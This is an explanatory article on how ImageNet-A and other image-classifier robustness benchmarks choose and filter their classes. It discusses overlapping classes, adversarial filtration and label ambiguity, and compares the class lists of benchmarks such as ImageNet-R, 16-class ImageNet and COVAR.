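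The rule against classes that are "often image backdrops" is vague, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how often. Many ordinary classes sometimes appear in the background, including "barn" and "cliff", which are both among the 200 they kept.

### The ways in which classes overlap

The last rule covers groups of classes that "tend to overlap". Hendrycks and colleagues list "honeycomb", "bee", "bee house" and "bee eater" as one group, and "eraser", "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case" as another. A third is "sink", "medicine cabinet", "pill bottle" and "band-aid". A pill bottle doesn't look like a sink, but a photograph of a bathroom may well show both.

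These groups therefore differ from "laptop" and "notebook computer", which are two names for one thing. Categories can overlap for several reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

**Synonyms.** WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer", but people now use the words interchangeably. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images labelled "laptop", and it classified 36% of them as "laptop" and 45% as "notebook". Counting either label as correct would raise its accuracy on the class to 80%.

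Some classes are synonyms only because of how people collected the images. In WordNet, a "sunglass" is a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, while "sunglasses" are dark glasses that protect the eyes from the sun. But both ImageNet classes contain pictures of sunglasses. Even perfect labels cannot separate two classes with the same content, so the only options are to merge them, drop one, or accept either answer.

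Some classes contain others. A bathtub is a kind of tub, so Vasudevan and colleagues accept "tub" for an image labelled "bathtub". They do not automatically accept "bathtub" for an image labelled "tub", because not every tub is a bathtub. They also treat "tusker" as a class that contains both the African and the Indian elephant. Peychev and colleagues point out, however, that female Indian elephants have short tusks or none. Luccioni and Rolnick take "tusker" to mean an elephant with long tusks, which would also exclude African elephants with short ones.

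The classes in the weasel family are even harder to separate. WordNet defines a weasel as a small carnivorous mammal with short legs and a long body and neck, which also describes minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets, three other ImageNet classes. In American usage, all of them can be called weasels. Vasudevan and colleagues treated the four as one class. Kisel and colleagues had their expert relabel the validation images and found that the original label was correct for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% of the black-footed ferrets.

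Classes can also overlap when neither contains the other. ImageNet has a class for cardigans and a class for wool, and Volkov and colleagues show a woollen cardigan that belongs to both. There are also cotton cardigans and woollen hats, so an annotator has to check each object for both properties.

**Classes whose objects share a scene** are also left out. Examples include Hendrycks and colleagues' bathroom and pencil groups, microphones and stages, and sea anemones and the fish that live among them. Often one object is part of another, such as a space bar on a keyboard or a wheel on a sports car. Kisel and colleagues reproduce an image labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a printer and an iPod. In most of these cases the class definitions are distinct but the photographs overlap, which affects a model's score in the same way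 as a backdrop class.

Classes are left out if their names could also describe something else. ImageNet, for example, has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. An ordinary classifier learns from images and numbered classes, so a shared name cannot mislead it directly. But people used the names to search for the images, and an ambiguous name can bring in the wrong ones. Luccioni and Rolnick report that 92% of the images in the class "kit fox", which is a particular species, are wrong because they show the young of other foxes, which are also called kits. Similarly, 52% of the "leaf beetle" images are wrong, and most of those show other beetles sitting on leaves. Many are ladybugs, which have their own class.

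The "tiger cat" class has both a shared name and an unclear definition. It is supposed to contain domestic cats with striped coats, but it also contains wild cats from South America and a good number of tigers. OpenCLIP classified 57% of the class's training images as tabby cats, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. It recognised 99% of the images in the "tiger" class, so Kisel and colleagues take the 24% as an estimate of the share of "tiger cat" images that show tigers.

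Models such as OpenCLIP also depend on how a class is named, because they compare the image with the text. ImageNet's "sorrel" is a reddish-brown horse, but the word more commonly refers to a plant. OpenCLIP classified none of these horses correctly when the class was named "sorrel", and 98% of them when it was named "common sorrel horse". The images and the model were the same both times, so the first result reflects the ambiguous name rather than a failure to recognise horses.

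Hendrycks and colleagues' bee group has more than one of these problems. Three of its four names contain the word "bee". Bees also appear in photographs of honeycombs and bee houses, and a bee eater is a bird that may have a bee in its beak.

### How common is overlap?

Which classes are left out depends on the definition used. Vasudevan and colleagues' list of classes to merge or to accept for one another has 26 classes in 11 groups, limited to synonyms and classes that contain others. Kisel and colleagues' 151 classes also include parts of objects and things that usually appear together. Much of the increase probably comes from this broader definition, though their method also differed. A benchmark that removed only the synonyms would keep most of those 151 classes.

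Duplicate photographs provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's definition. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, always with a different label. ImageNet's makers had evidently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. For 331 of the training copies, the researchers could check the label against a list of all acceptable labels for that image. They found that 219 of these labels (66%) were correct, so often both of a photograph's labels were true.

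Overlap is easier to deal with than the other problems because it requires at least two classes. It is enough to keep one class from each overlapping group, provided that models can no longer give the dropped classes as answers. ImageNet-A, for example, kept "bee" but has no "honeycomb", "bee house" or "bee eater". A model that chooses only among ImageNet-A's 200 classes therefore cannot lose a point for answering "honeycomb" when a bee is sitting on one.

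## How was the 200-class ImageNet-A test set made?

Hendrycks and colleagues picked the 200 classes by hand before they collected photographs. That list determined what they searched for, which classes the filtering networks could predict, and which class names the human reviewers had to know.

Besides satisfying the exclusions, the 200 classes were meant to cover most of the broad categories in ImageNet-1K. The list has 75 animals, and the other 125 classes are mostly manufactured objects, with some food, plants and landscape features. Only five classes are dog breeds (Chihuahua, golden retriever, Rottweiler, German shepherd and pug), which is 2.5% of the list, compared with 12% of ImageNet-1K. None of the five is a terrier.

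### Collecting and filtering the photographs

The photographs came from sites including iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. iNaturalist users have labelled millions of pictures of animals, and Flickr users tag pictures of objects. These labels and tags served as provisional class labels. For the dragonfly class alone, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 images from iNaturalist.

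Hendrycks and colleagues needed so many images because the filter discards most of them. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and ordinary classifiers get more than 90% of the images in these 200 classes right. Filtering that set would have left fewer than five images per class on average, and they note that some classes would have had none.

The filter used two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that Basart says the researchers chose because so many people use it. Both copies were first trained on ImageNet-1K. The researchers then trained one further on the 200 classes. They left the other unchanged but used only the 200 of its 1,000 logits for these classes, so it too could predict only these classes. The two copies had similar accuracy on ordinary images of the 200 classes.

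Each of the two networks classified ten crops of every photograph, usually the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. A photograph stayed in only if all twenty predictions were wrong. One reason to be this strict is that a classifier's answer can depend on the framing, so a classifier that mislabels one crop may well label another correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers called a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different images.

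The researchers also removed a photograph if either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence. They wanted mistakes like those that untargeted adversarial attacks produce, where the model gives the correct answer little probability. The rule also helps by removing many close calls between similar classes, because a network that can't clearly separate two classes usually gives both a fair amount of probability. In the earlier worked example, a classifier gave a Norwich terrier 44% for the correct breed and 54% for Norfolk terrier, so the rule would remove the photograph even though the prediction is wrong. The rule doesn't remove photographs where the network confidently picks the wrong lookalike.

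This way of building a test set is called adversarial filtration. Basart points out that researchers had used it on language datasets to remove only the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest.

A basic filter with ResNet-50 cut the dragonfly images from 81,413 to 8,925, or 11% of the original number. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify which of the checks it included. Filtering this way raises the share of wrong labels, as in any test set built from a model's failures. If 1% of the downloaded images were not dragonflies and all of those survived, they would make up about 9% of the remaining images.

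### Why the filter depends on the class list

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a honeycomb gets logits of 5 for "honeycomb", 3 for "bee" and 1 for "fly", with all others negligible, and that all ten crops give similar numbers. If "honeycomb" were on the list, the network would predict it and give "bee" only 12%, so the photograph would pass both tests and stay in the pool. Without "honeycomb", the same logits give "bee" 88%, so the network is right and the photograph is removed.

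The choice of classes therefore affects both which photographs of a bee are in the test set and which answers a model can give for them. For the network with 1,000 logits, removing a class from the list can only shrink the pool of photographs for the remaining classes. If "bee" has the highest logit among all the classes, it also has the highest among any smaller group that includes it, and removing another class can only raise its probability. This isn't guaranteed for the network with further training, because changing the list would change its training.

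This makes the finished set hard to edit. Adding "honeycomb" to ImageNet-A would mean going back to the original downloads, because the filter may have discarded bee photographs that would now qualify. Some of the iguana photographs probably passed the filter only because a network classified them as "agama", another kind of lizard, and they might not have passed without that class on the list.

### The cap on repeated confusions

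Even with classes chosen by hand, some confusions were far more common than others. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Persian cat and lynx, both on the class list. The set could have contained many images of cats mistaken for other cats, so they filtered the images again to make a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times. They wanted a dense confusion matrix, with errors spread over many cells.

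The cap has the same purpose as the choice of classes. Leaving out the terriers removes a confusion the researchers could foresee, and the cap limits those they missed or decided to accept. It probably affects similar classes most, since they tend to produce the most frequent confusions. But the cap applies regardless of how serious a confusion is. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a dragonfly that a classifier mistook for a skunk because of its black and white colouring. If that had happened hundreds of times, the cap would have discarded most of those errors too.

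The dragonfly shortlist had 1,452 images. If each image counted towards one confusion, the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 of the other 199 classes, since 96 classes capped at 15 images each would give only 1,440. Only 14 of those 199 classes are insects, and they could account for at most 210 images. In at least 1,242 images, then, a network mistook a dragonfly for something that isn't an insect. This is partly because the cap excluded any surplus images of dragonflies mistaken for flies or grasshoppers.

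The cap gives weaker protection for a group of similar classes. The list includes three lizards (iguana, agama and African chameleon), which can be confused with one another in six ways, counting each direction separately. At 15 images each, these confusions could supply at most 90 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, or 1.2%. But a class has only 37.5 images on average, so as many as 30 of a typical lizard's images could be ones that a network mistook for one of the other two lizards.

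The cap also applies only to the mistakes of the filtering networks. Another model could mistake every iguana in the set for an agama.

### Review by people who knew the classes

Graduate students then went through the shortlists by hand. They kept images that were valid, showed only one class and were "high-quality", which Basart explains meant a single, recognisable example of the target class. Labelling ImageNet-A and its companion set took several months.

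To check whether a picture contains a second class, a reviewer has to know the other classes. Someone asked only whether a picture contains a bee has no reason to notice that the yellow flowers around it are rapeseed, which is also on the list. The team therefore had the students memorise the classes. Memorising even a few hundred names is hard, and memorising 1,000 would be much harder.

The reviewers chose 80 of the 1,452 shortlisted dragonflies, about one in a thousand of the images originally downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have chosen hundreds more, so the reviewers evidently passed over many usable images. The paper doesn't describe how the reviewers chose among these. If they preferred photographs with amusing or surprising predictions, for example, the set would contain more egregious errors than the filter alone would have produced.

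### Does the list follow its own rules?

In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues print two different lists of 200 classes under the ImageNet-A heading. The list that begins with "stingray" matches the classes in the dataset published on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The list that begins with "goldfish" includes "snow leopard", their own example of a class to leave out, and has no Persian cat. It appears to be there by mistake, since it has the same classes and WordNet identifiers as the list that Hendrycks and colleagues give for ImageNet-R.

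The "stingray" list follows every example in the paper, but it includes classes that seem to have the same problems as the ones it leaves out.

| Kind of class to avoid | Left out | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | Norwich and Norfolk terrier | iguana, agama and African chameleon; three butterflies |
| Rare | snow leopard | no clear case |
| Changed since 2012 | iPod | dial telephone |
| Coarse | spiral | mask |
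| Backdrop | valley | cliff |
| Overlapping | honeycomb, bee house and bee eater | bee; candle and jack-o'-lantern |

Two of these are easy to defend, because the other classes in the bee group were left out and dial telephones no longer change in design.

The lizards are harder to justify. Most people can recognize a chameleon by its curled tail and swivelling eyes, but few could tell an agama from an iguana. Covering broad categories is a reason to include one lizard, but not three. The butterflies are less of a problem. Confusing the orange and black monarch with the white cabbage butterfly is a fairly obvious mistake. But the third class, "lycaenid", is a family of several thousand species, so it might also break the rule against coarse classes.

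"Candle" is a problematic class. In Peychev and colleagues' map, it shares a superclass with "torch", which is also on the list. A lit jack-o'-lantern often has a candle inside, so either label could be correct for a photograph of one. Hendrycks and colleagues do show a real error between these two classes in the paper's best-known example, where a network called a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence although there was no pumpkin or carved face. "Wine bottle" and "goblet" often stand on the same table, so a photograph could also fit both of those labels.

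"Cliff" seems as much a backdrop as "valley". A photograph of a bison below a cliff is as ambiguous as one of a bison in a valley, and "bison" is on the list. Reviewers could catch backdrops and shared scenes one photograph at a time, because they were supposed to reject any image that showed two of the classes. That rule doesn't help with agamas and iguanas, which look alike even when a photograph shows only one of them.

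Without definitions, it is hard to say whether any of these classes breaks a rule. The paper reports no scoring rule for the choice, such as a limit on how similar two classes may be, and no check of whether different people would have chosen the same classes. It also doesn't say how many classes each rule removed, and its list of overlapping groups ends with "and so on". Another team following the same description could reasonably have dropped two of the lizards and kept the snow leopard.

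### ImageNet-O and its own 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues made a companion set, ImageNet-O, for a different task, out-of-distribution detection. It contains 2,000 images of things that are not in ImageNet-1K, such as verdigris, the green coating that forms on copper. Any label a classifier gives these images is wrong, so the test measures whether the classifier is less confident about them than about familiar things. A system could use that lower confidence to flag the image or ask a person.

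The images came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The researchers removed everything that belonged to ImageNet-1K, kept images that a ResNet-50 had assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, and then selected the best by hand. This filter also selected for model failures, but the failure here was overconfidence rather than a wrong label.

The 200 classes define what counts as familiar. A model that can classify them is run on their 10,000 ordinary validation images and on the 2,000 unfamiliar ones, and each image $x$ gets an anomaly score,

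$$s(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. A less confident prediction means a higher score. Suppose a system flags every image above some threshold. Its precision is the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, and its recall is the share of unfamiliar images that it flags. The benchmark reports the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds. Guessing at random gives about 16.7%, because 2,000 of the 12,000 images are unfamiliar.

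For these classes, Hendrycks and colleagues repeat only the aim of covering most broad categories and don't mention egregious errors or overlap. The list shares 59 classes with ImageNet-A and has only 16 animals, none of them dogs. It includes six classes from the groups that ImageNet-A's rules single out as overlapping. Five of them share a group with another class on the list: pill bottle, medicine chest and Band Aid are in the bathroom group, and pencil sharpener and eraser are in the pencil group. The sixth, honeycomb, is the only class on the list from the bee group, so it has nothing to overlap with there.

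Overlap matters less here because the anomaly score doesn't depend on which class the model chose. If a photograph of a medicine chest also shows a pill bottle, a model can answer "pill bottle" with 95% confidence without being penalized, since it has correctly treated the image as familiar. On ImageNet-A, the same kind of answer would count as an error.

Overlapping classes can still do some harm. If a model divides its probability evenly between two classes, neither can get more than 50%, which makes an ordinary photograph look unfamiliar. Basart describes this problem for datasets with many similar classes. ImageNet-O's list has both "cucumber" and "zucchini", which could easily split a model's confidence.

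One result suggests that splitting confidence between similar classes has only a small effect on ImageNet-O. If the effect were large, the highest logit should be a clearly better anomaly score than the highest probability, since a logit doesn't shrink when a similar class also has a high one. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the logit score on more than ten models and found it slightly worse overall. With DenseNet-121 the result fell from 16.1% to 15.8%, and with a larger network it rose from 20.5% to 20.6%. This is only indirect evidence, because the two scores differ in other ways and the unfamiliar images were selected to be hard.

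## How do other benchmarks choose their classes?

Hendrycks and colleagues needed 200 classes for which they could find many photographs that a classifier mislabels. Designers with other purposes have chosen very different classes. Some dropped classes by hand, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, while others merged classes, kept only two, or used those that two datasets shared. One recent team asked a language model to choose. For two benchmarks, designers looked for classes where a model is likely to rely on the background.

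Some testers don't limit a model's answers to the benchmark's chosen classes. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) scored models on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, to keep the task the same on every test set. A model could therefore call a pug in ImageNet-A a bull mastiff, which isn't one of ImageNet-A's classes.

### ImageNet-R and its 31 dogs

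ImageNet-R's designers shared the two aims behind ImageNet-A, serious errors and reliable labels, but they also needed classes that people draw, sew and sculpt. ImageNet's organisers had told annotators to collect photographs and no paintings or drawings, so most renditions would be new to a classifier trained on ImageNet. "Triceratops" is an exception because there are no live ones to photograph, so its ImageNet pictures are mostly renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that class as one reason for using a subset, and they leave it off their list.

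They searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Paid annotators then picked out the images that really showed, say, a cartoon lighthouse. Finally, graduate students checked the labels and removed images that fitted more than one class.

ImageNet-R needed classes with renditions, so it shares only 86 of its 200 classes with ImageNet-A, going by the WordNet identifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues print. ImageNet-A includes the parking meter, soap dispenser and manhole cover, which few people draw, while ImageNet-R includes the giant panda, pirate ship and violin.

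It also has 31 dog breeds, compared with five in ImageNet-A. Breeds make up 15.5% of its classes, more than the 12% in ImageNet-1K, even though the designers used a subset partly to avoid breed confusions. The likely reason is that people make a lot of pictures and toys of dogs.

Some of these breeds, such as the dalmatian and the pug, are easy to tell apart in any medium, including cartoons. But the list also has both the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mainly in size, and a drawing or a plush toy gives little idea of how big the dog is. The Scottish terrier and the West Highland white terrier differ most obviously in colour, which a line drawing leaves out. The designers' argument against asking annotators to label terrier renditions applies to the poodles too, and is probably stronger for them.

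ImageNet-R also keeps "snow leopard", which was too rare for ImageNet-A. A good supply of drawings and toys could make up for the shortage of photographs, so the two choices may be consistent. But "leopard" and "cheetah" are also on the list, and without colour the snow leopard loses its pale grey coat, one of the easiest ways to recognise it.

ImageNet-R's dog breeds weaken the claim that its errors are egregious, but only to a limited extent. If a model that misnamed a dog picked one of the other 199 classes at random, it would choose another breed 15% of the time, compared with 2% on ImageNet-A. Real models would confuse breeds far more often than that. But if all classes had equally many images, dogs would make up only 15.5% of the test set. A ResNet-50 gets about 64% of ImageNet-R wrong, so even if it mistook every dog for another breed, those errors would make up only 24% of its mistakes.

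The claim is reasonably accurate for a network like that, though some of its other mistakes will be like mistaking a leopard for a cheetah. The claim gets weaker as models improve, because a model with a 15% error rate could, in principle, make all its mistakes by confusing dog breeds. The ImageNet-R paper doesn't break down errors by type, so the list alone can't support the claim.

### Merging similar classes

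A designer can also merge similar classes instead of dropping some of them, for example by labelling every terrier photograph "dog". Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) did this in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, which compared people with networks on the same distorted images. People can't choose quickly from 1,000 names, and most don't know what a Norfolk terrier is. The researchers therefore used 16 everyday categories, including dog, bird, car, truck, chair and knife, and assigned ImageNet classes to them using WordNet. The resulting dataset is known as 16-class ImageNet.

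Sixteen classes form 120 pairs, few enough to check one by one. Car and truck are perhaps the closest pair, and most people would notice even that mistake. Merging classes also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the task doesn't require expert knowledge.

Restricted ImageNet goes further, with nine groups of animals: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used it to study networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. An attack on a picture of a dog succeeds only if the network mistakes the dog for another kind of animal, such as a cat or a fish, and not just for another breed. However, every class is an animal, so the benchmark can't show whether a network would mistake an animal for an object, such as a cat for a candle.

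Merging raises a question that dropping doesn't: how should a tester turn a network's 1,000 probabilities into a few? One option is to add them up. If $G$ is the set of original classes in a group, the group's probability is

$$P(G) = \sum_{k \in G} p_k$$

In the earlier example with 44% for Norwich terrier and 54% for Norfolk terrier, adding up the probabilities in each group gives "dog" at least 98%, and the mistake disappears. But adding favours large groups. Suppose a network gives a blurred photo of a cat 6% for each of the five domestic cat classes and 0.4% for each of the 120 dog breeds. "Dog" wins by 48% to 30%, even though every cat class scored 15 times higher than any breed. Taking the group of the single most likely class gives "cat", and so does averaging within each group. Training the network on the merged classes from the start avoids having to choose between these methods.

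Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, merged classes for a different reason. They wanted to test whether a classifier that has learned "bird" from some species recognises others. They hand-picked 25 broad classes from ImageNet-22K, including bird, fish, footwear, musical instrument and vehicle. They then fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K to name the broad class, using only the subtypes in ImageNet-1K. Accuracy was noticeably lower on subtypes found only in ImageNet-22K.

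The same paper gives exact figures for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. When the researchers left one to four subtypes of each group out of training, the error rate averaged 13.2% on the subtypes used in training and 59.7% on the others. So merging classes doesn't necessarily make a test easy. These errors are also mistakes between groups, such as calling an unfamiliar bird a fish, so most should be fairly serious.

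However, the boundaries between merged classes still cause some of the old problems. The 25 include both "cat" and "big cat". WordNet puts the lynx under "cat", but a person could reasonably choose "big cat". "Appliance" and "electronic equipment" are no easier to separate. "Geological formation" is a coarse class that covers both cliffs and valleys. It also describes backdrops, so a photograph of a bison in a valley fits it as well as it fits "hoofed animal".

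The choice of which classes to merge can depend on a benchmark's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetView StoreFronts, which they released alongside ImageNet-R, to test the effect of a new country, year or camera. They cropped businesses out of street photographs and combined types that look alike, such as drugstores and pharmacies, which left 20 classes. "Dentist" and "veterinary care" are still separate, though a passer-by might well confuse them without reading the sign.

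### Two classes that nobody confuses

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with just two classes, birds and bicycles, the fewest a classifier can distinguish. Defenders submit a classifier, which may abstain when its confidence is low. Attackers then look for any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle that it misclassifies with high confidence.

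The contest needs classes that people can łeasily tell apart, because the attacker can submit any picture and people have to decide what it shows. In an ordinary adversarial attack, the change to the image is so small that the original label still applies. Here, a disputed label would leave the winner in dispute. Many attacks using Norwich and Norfolk terriers would cause such disputes, because the breeds differ mainly in their ears. People will rarely disagree about whether something is a bird or a bicycle, although a picture of a sparrow on a handlebar isn't an unambiguous example of either.

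This is the only list here on which every error is guaranteed to be egregious, because no ordinary person would confuse its two classes. The guarantee depends on restricting the answers as well as the images. If the classifier could also answer "tricycle", it could make a forgivable mistake.

### Taking what two datasets share, or drawing at random

The classes in *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) follow from how its designers collected photographs. They asked paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions about rotation, viewpoint and background, to stop classifiers from relying on usual settings and poses. The dataset has 313 classes of household object, but only 113 of them also occur in ImageNet-1K, so tests of ordinary ImageNet classifiers have to use those 113.

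The classes shared by ObjectNet and ImageNet-1K weren't chosen to make errors serious. They exclude terriers only because dogs are hard to photograph at a prescribed angle, and they include many household objects that resemble each other. The two datasets also divide objects into classes differently. ObjectNet has a single "chair" class, while ImageNet-1K has separate classes for folding chairs and rocking chairs, so one ObjectNet photograph can have several correct labels. Janouskova and colleagues use a score that accepts more than one label on ObjectNet, but ordinary accuracy on the other ImageNet-based test sets.

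A random draw removes the designer's judgement from the choice of classes. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, test classifiers on computer-generated images in which, for example, snow gets gradually heavier. Before adding snow, they checked how closely their generated images resembled real ImageNet images, using 200 images from each of 100 randomly selected classes. A ResNet-50 recognised 68% of the images made from a plain text description and 74% of those made from a description learned from ImageNet's photographs.

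Random selection suits that check because the check tests whether the generator can imitate ImageNet as a whole. A random 100 classes will contain about 12 dog breeds on average, along with the usual share of coarse and overlapping classes, so random selection would be a poor way to make errors serious.

Nobody has to identify the animal in a generated image, because the generator was given the class name, but a strong effect can distort the image until it no longer shows that class. Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter to catch such images. On a set labelled by people, it removed 88% of the bad images and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter, which only compared the image with the class name, removed 90% of the bad images but discarded 36% of the good ones. A filter like this can make labels more reliable without dropping any classes, but it doesn't stop a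 classifier from confusing two breeds of terrier.

The amount of training required also limits the number of classes, because the method needs a separately trained add-on to the generator for every combination of class and effect. With 14 effects, 100 classes need 1,400 add-ons, and all 1,000 classes would need 14,000.

Some designers give no rule for choosing classes. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, don't explain how they picked the 100 ImageNet classes in their set of 1,000 blurry photographs. They collected the photographs by searching for each class name plus "blurry", to check whether performance on artificial blur predicts performance on real blur.

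### Classes with misleading surroundings

ImageNet-A leaves out classes that often form the background of a photograph. Hard ImageNet consists of 15 ImageNet classes, such as the ski, the volleyball and the balance beam, that Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) selected because classifiers rely heavily on the background to recognise them. They also added outlines of the objects, so that a tester can cover the balance beam and check whether the model still predicts one.

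The main worry here is the correct answers. A model that sees a gymnast in a sports hall and answers "balance beam" is right, and its accuracy doesn't reveal that it ignored the beam. The benchmark needs classes for which this shortcut usually works, so its designers had every reason to pick ones that a test of egregious errors might avoid. (ImageNet-A does include the balance beam and the volleyball, but only in photographs that fooled its filtering networks.)

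Janouskova and colleagues' results fit this purpose. They used a detector to crop each image to what seemed to be its main object, then compared accuracy on the crops with accuracy on the full images. On Hard ImageNet, cropping lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a conventional image classifier, from 81.3% to 76.4%, and that of SigLIP2, which matches images to text, from 74.4% to 57.3%. But part of this drop comes from crops of the wrong object. When the researchers told the detector what to look for and let ConvNeXt use both the crop and the full image, it was more accurate than with the full image alone.

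CounterAnimal, introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), uses animals' surroundings to produce wrong answers. It divides iNaturalist photographs of each of 45 animal classes into two groups by background. One group shows the animal in a setting where CLIP (the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces) does well, such as a polar bear on snow. The other shows it in a rarer setting where CLIP does worse, such as on grass.

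Animals are a sensible choice for this, since most have a typical habitat and iNaturalist has photographs of them in other places. But an all-animal list makes fine-grained errors more likely. The design limits the effect of these errors by comparing each class with itself. If jaguars are hard to tell from cheetahs, accuracy should fall in both groups and the difference between them should stay the same.

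The defence works only if background is the sole difference between the two groups, and it doesn't seem to be. In Janouskova and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt got 87.3% right on common backgrounds and 71.6% on rare ones, a gap of 15.6 points. If the background caused that gap, cropping to the animal should have closed most of it, but 11.5 points remained. For SigLIP2, the gap shrank only from 9.5 points to 7.9. A crop still includes a little background, so these figures somewhat understate its influence, but something else about the photographs with rare backgrounds probably makes them harder.

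### Letting a language model choose

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) suspected the same thing and used a language model to find out what kinds of error CLIP makes on CounterAnimal. They then used the language model to select the classes for their own benchmark, COVAR.

The first stage of their analysis finds which part of the image CLIP relied on. It divides the image into regions of similar content, hides each region in turn, and measures how much worse the image matches the class name CLIP predicted. If the important regions lie mostly outside the foreground objects, the analysis classifies the error as background-driven. If they lie on the foreground, the second stage asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

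At this stage GPT-4o gets only the two class names and a few questions, not the photograph. One question is whether a person would easily confuse the two, and GPT-4o must answer "similar" or "different". The examples given are all easy, with siamang and chimpanzee labelled similar and lion and bicycle labelled different. Agarwal and colleagues say the purpose is to separate fine-grained confusion from egregious failures, so this step is in effect an automated version of the untrained-person test that Peychev and colleagues applied by hand.

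The method classed 60.4% of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal as fine-grained and only 6.7% as background-driven, compared with 46.6% and 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet images. The higher fine-grained share is consistent with Peychev and colleagues' finding that fine-grained errors are much more common among organisms than among artifacts.

Backgrounds caused almost the same share of CLIP's errors in both halves of CounterAnimal, at 6.2% on common backgrounds and 7.3% on rare ones. CLIP got 32.1% of the common-background images wrong and 46.6% of the rare-background images. Background-driven errors therefore rose from about 2.0% of images in the common half to 3.4% in the rare half, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of the rest to differences in pose, size and viewpoint.

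That probably goes too far, because a background can also change which of two similar-looking classes CLIP predicts. Suppose a jaguar photographed on open grassland gets almost equal scores for "jaguar" and "cheetah", and the grass makes "cheetah" score slightly higher. The method would count this error as fine-grained because CLIP relied mostly on the animal, even though CLIP might have labeled the same jaguar correctly in a forest. The 1.4 points are therefore better read as a minimum.

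For COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to propose 30 to 40 ImageNet classes that were diverse in meaning and appearance. They asked for both living and non-living things, with only a few representatives of large groups such as dog breeds and birds. The final list of 33 classes has 19 animals and 14 other things, including an airship, a pretzel and a suspension bridge. Six of the animals are birds and none are dogs. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers changed any of GPT-4o's suggestions.

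They then used an image editor to put 50 pictures of each class into 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. That made 33,000 images. Eleven further changes, including flips, new viewpoints and smaller objects, brought the total to 396,000.

The list fits its instructions fairly well, but it did little to remove minor errors. GPT-4o judged 43.7% of the original CLIP's errors on the images with new backgrounds to be between similar classes, compared with 46.6% on ordinary ImageNet images. This is because CLIP could still answer with any of the 1,000 class names. It could call a trailer truck a "moving van" or a chimpanzee a "siamang", which would have been impossible if its answers had been limited to the 33 classes on the list. The share of errors attributed to the background did rise, from 9.1% to 15.6%, as the designers intended.

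The selection also matters because a new background affected some classes much more than others. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average compared with the original photographs. It hardly changed for the chimpanzee and the warplane, but dropped by more than 50 points for the slug and the alligator lizard. A different, equally diverse set of 33 classes could have produced quite a different average.

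Agarwal and colleagues validated one part of the method. They compared their automatic outlines of foreground objects with existing outlines for 12,419 ImageNet images and found an average overlap of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. They report no similar check of GPT-4o's verdicts, though they could easily have compared a sample with Peychev and colleagues' superclasses or with ordinary people's answers.

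It would help to check GPT-4o's answers against human ones, because a one-word answer leaves no room for doubtful pairs like goblet and vase. Class names alone can also mislead, as "crane" and "tiger cat" do, and without the image GPT-4o can't account for a dog in a cat costume. Still, a language model can judge thousands of pairs by one written standard, which a human panel is unlikely to do. With a published check against human answers, it could be a practical way to screen a class list before anyone collects images.

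### The lists side by side

The last column of the table gives a typical minor or ambiguous error that each list still allows, assuming models answer only from that list unless noted otherwise. For the two benchmarks about surroundings, it instead gives the error or shortcut that matters most.

| Benchmark | Classes | How the designers chose them | What is left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 200 | By hand, leaving out near-identical, rare, changed, coarse, backdrop and overlapping classes | One lizard for another |
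| ImageNet-R | 200 | By hand, favouring things that people draw or make | One dog breed for another |
| 16-class ImageNet | 16 | Merging classes under everyday names | Car for truck |
| Restricted ImageNet | 9 | Merging animals into broad groups | Few minor errors, but no test of animals against objects |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich's broad classes | 25 | By hand, to test unfamiliar subtypes | "Big cat" for a lynx |
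| StreetView StoreFronts | 20 | Merging businesses that look alike | Dentist for vet |
| Bird-or-bicycle | 2 | Two classes that nobody confuses | No minor errors |
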